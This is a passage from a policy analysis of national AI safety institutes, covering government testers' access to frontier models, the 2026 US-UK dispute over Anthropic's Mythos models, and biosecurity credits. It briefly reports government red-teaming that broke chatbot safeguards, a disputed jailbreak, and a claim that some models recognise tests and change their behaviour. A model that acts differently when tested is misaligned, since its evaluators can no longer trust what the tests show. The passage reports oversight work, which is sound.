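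Lack of access to companies' models can limit a body that wants to test them, as it probably does in Japan or Canada, but it can't explain why some governments set up bodies that hardly try. China is the best example. Several leading developers are Chinese, and the government has ample means to make them cooperate. Yet China's association had no testers of its own in 2025, because its founders and the party had wanted something else from it. India's institute has also done little, although its government has money for AI and there are three new domestic models it could test.

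### Why developers favour one or two testers

A developer that worries about leaks will not want to give an unreleased model to ten governments, but it may be willing to share the model with one that has secure buildings and skilled staff. That government's testers then gain experience, which makes them the obvious choice to test the next model. After a few rounds, the other governments rely on their results.

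In April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

Later that month, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She particularly wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada.

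This interest could speed or slow the spread of AI safety bodies. A government that can read a British report within a week has less need for its own testers, but it may also decide that it wants a similar body and ask for help to build one. Australia seems to have done so. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia announced its own institute that November. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped to organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British body had become a template for others. If the visit came before the announcement, it is the most direct link yet between a British official and another country's decision.

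The hub may therefore make governments more likely to set up a body but less likely to give it much to do. Australia's testers could concentrate on local problems and leave biological weapons to testers in London, which is sensible as long as the London testers can get access to the models.

### When companies want a government tester

A company that sells the same AI model in fifty countries would rather pass one set of tests than fifty. It also benefits from the testing. Davies's team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how, so that it could repair them. A state body without regulatory powers offers developers this expert testing for free and cannot fine them for what it finds. On this view, the companies' dominance speeds up the spread of national safety bodies.

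The firms had influence from the beginning. The New York Times traced the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was advancing. Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. The newspaper did not report that any of the three proposed an institute, but their account would have made it easier for ministers to justify one.

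The companies welcomed the American body as well. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements with it in August 2024, Jason Kwon of OpenAI hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "amazing" that governments were setting up safety institutes. Jackson (2024) quoted both men in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* and noted that the agreements were not legally binding.

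These statements are good evidence that developers wanted capable testers in London and Washington, but weaker evidence that they wanted a dozen more elsewhere. A company that prefers common tests might be happiest if every other government accepted the British and American results, and many companies in India were unenthusiastic about dealing with another office. Company support probably helped the first bodies get started and gave later governments the impression that industry did not mind. Few, if any, countries appear to have set up a body because a developer asked for one.

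### The 2026 dispute over access

According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister told Parliament in June 2026 that developers respected the AI Security Institute very much, and said, "That is why it has early access". Events that summer showed that the developers' respect might not be enough for early access.

On 12 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. As written, the order also covered British government testers. Anthropic could not easily separate its customers by nationality, so it cut off all of them. According to RUSI, the American government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with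 White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told officials in three calls that the flaw was not a true jailbreak. The models returned after some weeks of talks.

America's allies objected. Within a day, Australian experts and citizens had addressed an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) to the prime minister, two other ministers and the country's new AI Safety Institute. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. When the national institutes met in Seoul in July, delegates asked the United States to tell them sooner about any similar step. According to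 Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, feared that American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

Allies also could not easily find out what the US government planned. The White House intended to show its testing framework, finished in August, only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That month, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access.

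On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards, only to approved American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the company had left the British institute out of its testing before a release. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the exclusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quoted a letter to the MP Liam Byrne in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that it did not have access and wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

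Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. An unnamed official explained the request by saying that these were American companies and that the United States followed this policy with every new frontier model, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

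The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who was in New York that week to propose that the institute take a leading part in international AI safety, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. The next day Narayan said in a speech that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

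The support for each part of this story varies a good deal:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| In June the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models | The commerce secretary's letter |
| The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | The institute's director, in writing |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers | Two unnamed sources, one of them a senior American official; an unnamed British official later confirmed the report |
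| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | British officials' suspicions; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request in October | The Telegraph's report; Narayan spoke of talks to "retain" access |
| The British institute was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan, in a public speech; the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Narayan's example, the testing of a Google model, does not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had started to share their models again. Politico had reported a request to those two companies, not to Google. It is also unclear whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1. When journalists asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Reuters in The Indian Express.

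The dispute is a better test of some of the four claimed effects than of others. It strongly supports the claim that other countries come to rely on a hub, and it shows the risk of doing so. When the British institute lost access to a model, every government that relied on its reports also lost its best independent source. The dispute also shows how quickly even the best-funded body could come to exist in name only. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI.

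There is still little evidence on whether losing access slows adoption. No government is known to have closed its safety body or cancelled a planned one because of the dispute, though a minister who quietly dropped an idea would have had no reason to announce it. If anything, campaigners in Australia treated their country's institute as one of the bodies that should respond.

### The firm or its home government

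Testers need the developer's consent, and since the summer of 2026 they have also needed the American government not to object. The binding constraint on a foreign body that wants to test a model is whichever of these conditions is not met.

Until June 2026 the developer almost always decided which countries got access to its models. In April Anthropic chose to give Mythos Preview to Britain but not to France or Japan, and no public American order required either decision. The June directive reversed this by preventing Anthropic from selling its models abroad, although it wanted to.

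OpenAI faced similar pressure later in June, when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told his staff that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases, but he went along with it. In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations that could use the companies' strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that a White House official denied that the White House approved releases and called participation voluntary.

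In September, two American companies launched powerful models under the same administration but treated the British institute differently. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that de Zoete told Parliament OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1. If American policy alone decided access, the two companies would probably have acted alike.

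The difference can be explained even if the companies had little freedom. The White House reportedly wanted to see models before Britain did, not to withhold them permanently, so it may have finished with Astra sooner. Mythos 5.1 also had looser safeguards, which would have made officials more cautious. Anthropic had more to fear from refusing, because the government had already named it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of AI. RUSI thought a company in that position had little room to refuse what was officially a voluntary request.

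Trump's June order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before other partners get it. If the developer releases the model publicly soon afterwards, a foreign institute may have only a few days to run its tests. One such institute needed six days in April to publish its first results on Mythos Preview, and it would want longer to find a flaw, report it and check the fix.

The American government now seems to restrict foreign safety bodies' access to the strongest American models more than the developers do. Once a body has access, the developer still decides most other things, including how much of the model testers can examine and whether they learn anything about its training. A company can also have its own reasons to give the American government priority. RUSI pointed out that giving it early access could help a company win public contracts.

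Britain's experience complicates the view that alliances drive the spread of AI safety bodies. Britain is one of America's closest allies and shares intelligence with it, yet it still had to lobby to keep its access to pre-release testing. A government with less influence could not count on the same result. If countries set up these bodies mainly to get such access, Britain's experience would give others a reason to hesitate. Much less has changed for the many bodies that have never had it.

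### Company support and the biosecurity credits

Developers also offer governments resources. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide up to £200 million in model credits for British work on biosecurity. This work includes the new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the government had committed £100 million. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, would contribute expertise, according to Eastern Eye. If the full £200 million in credits went to the lab, companies would supply two-thirds of its resources.

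A credit is a prepaid right to use a company's models. The company sets the price of its credits, and running the models probably costs it less than that price, so £200 million in credits is a smaller gift than £200 million in cash. The credits could still be very useful, because they would let the lab's scientists work with systems that Britain cannot build for itself.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. Another order from Washington like the one in June could make the lab's credits worthless. The lab might also discover that a donor's model makes it much easier to create a dangerous virus, and would then have to criticise a company it relied on. The British government could reduce this risk by fixing the credits for several years in advance and letting the lab publish without the donors' agreement. Few details of the lab's remit or the terms of the credits are public.

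The AI Security Institute is in a different position because its extra £120 million comes from the Treasury. It depends on developers much more for access than for money. A smaller country might be tempted to accept credits or staff from a developer in place of a public budget. The resulting body could look impressive but would find it hard to publish bad news about its main supporter.

Company support for state testing is most credible when the company has something to lose from it. In 2026, as Gizmodo noted, OpenAI called for a stronger American testing body, shortly before officials told that body to pause its public reports. A sceptic would say that voluntary testing suits OpenAI because it makes compulsory rules seem less urgent. Europe offers some evidence for this view. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They seem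 less keen on state testing when the state can act on the results.

### Legal rights, shared testing and open models

The EU has gone furthest in making access a legal right. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints. RUSI preferred this to the American order because the EU published its rules, while the American threshold is secret. Access required by law is also more likely to continue than access under a voluntary agreement if a company becomes less willing to cooperate.

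But it might not have helped in September, because the Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. If an American export order and a European demand for access conflicted, the developer would have to break one law or withdraw from the European market. Few other governments could expect a similar demand to succeed. A developer might accept intrusive tests to keep its customers in the EU, but it could more easily leave a small country, whose government could then no longer use its legal right to test the developer's models.

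Even complete access would not solve every problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including an American court's use of sentencing software, the British institute and developers' own promises. It rates each on six questions, such as whether anyone outside could correct or stop the system. Rost suggests that forcing a company to disclose how its software worked would largely fix the problem with the sentencing tool, but not the problem with frontier models, because some of them can recognise a test and change their behaviour. He made all the ratings himself and offers his conclusions as hypotheses. His argument also applies to developers' own tests, which a model can recognise just as easily. The British institute is studying this behaviour, and deep access helps it do so.

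Countries could also share the work. A group of governments would have more money, more languages and a larger market to bargain with than any one of them. Members of the Network already share some of the work through joint tests, but they still need access to the models they test.

Oxford researchers including Robert Trager and Amro Awad therefore proposed that Britain join with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to build frontier AI together, as Europeans did with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. All four of these countries have an AI safety body, and the project would give those bodies at least one strong developer that answered to their own governments. The project would be extremely expensive, and its models might still lag behind the American ones that the testers most want to see. A white paper from the University of Surrey considered it all but impossible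 for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China, and looked for cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the remedy most governments could use straight away. Testers can examine one without anyone's permission, remove its safeguards, inspect its internal workings and repeat a test as often as they like, which is more than many developers allow with a closed model. The main cost is the hardware to run it. The best open models are also close to the frontier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, matched or beat Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web.

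An AI safety body that focused on open models might fill a gap. White House officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models for security risks, according to unnamed sources cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Countries that build services on open Chinese models have good reason to check them. Singapore, for example, has based part of its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

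Open models are still an incomplete substitute. RUSI judged that closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of hacking, which is where governments most want a warning. Testers also get an open model on the same day as criminals, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A small institute could tell hospitals and banks what attackers could now do, but it could not ask the developer to fix the problem first, and its finance minister would have to decide whether that limited role justified paying thirty staff.
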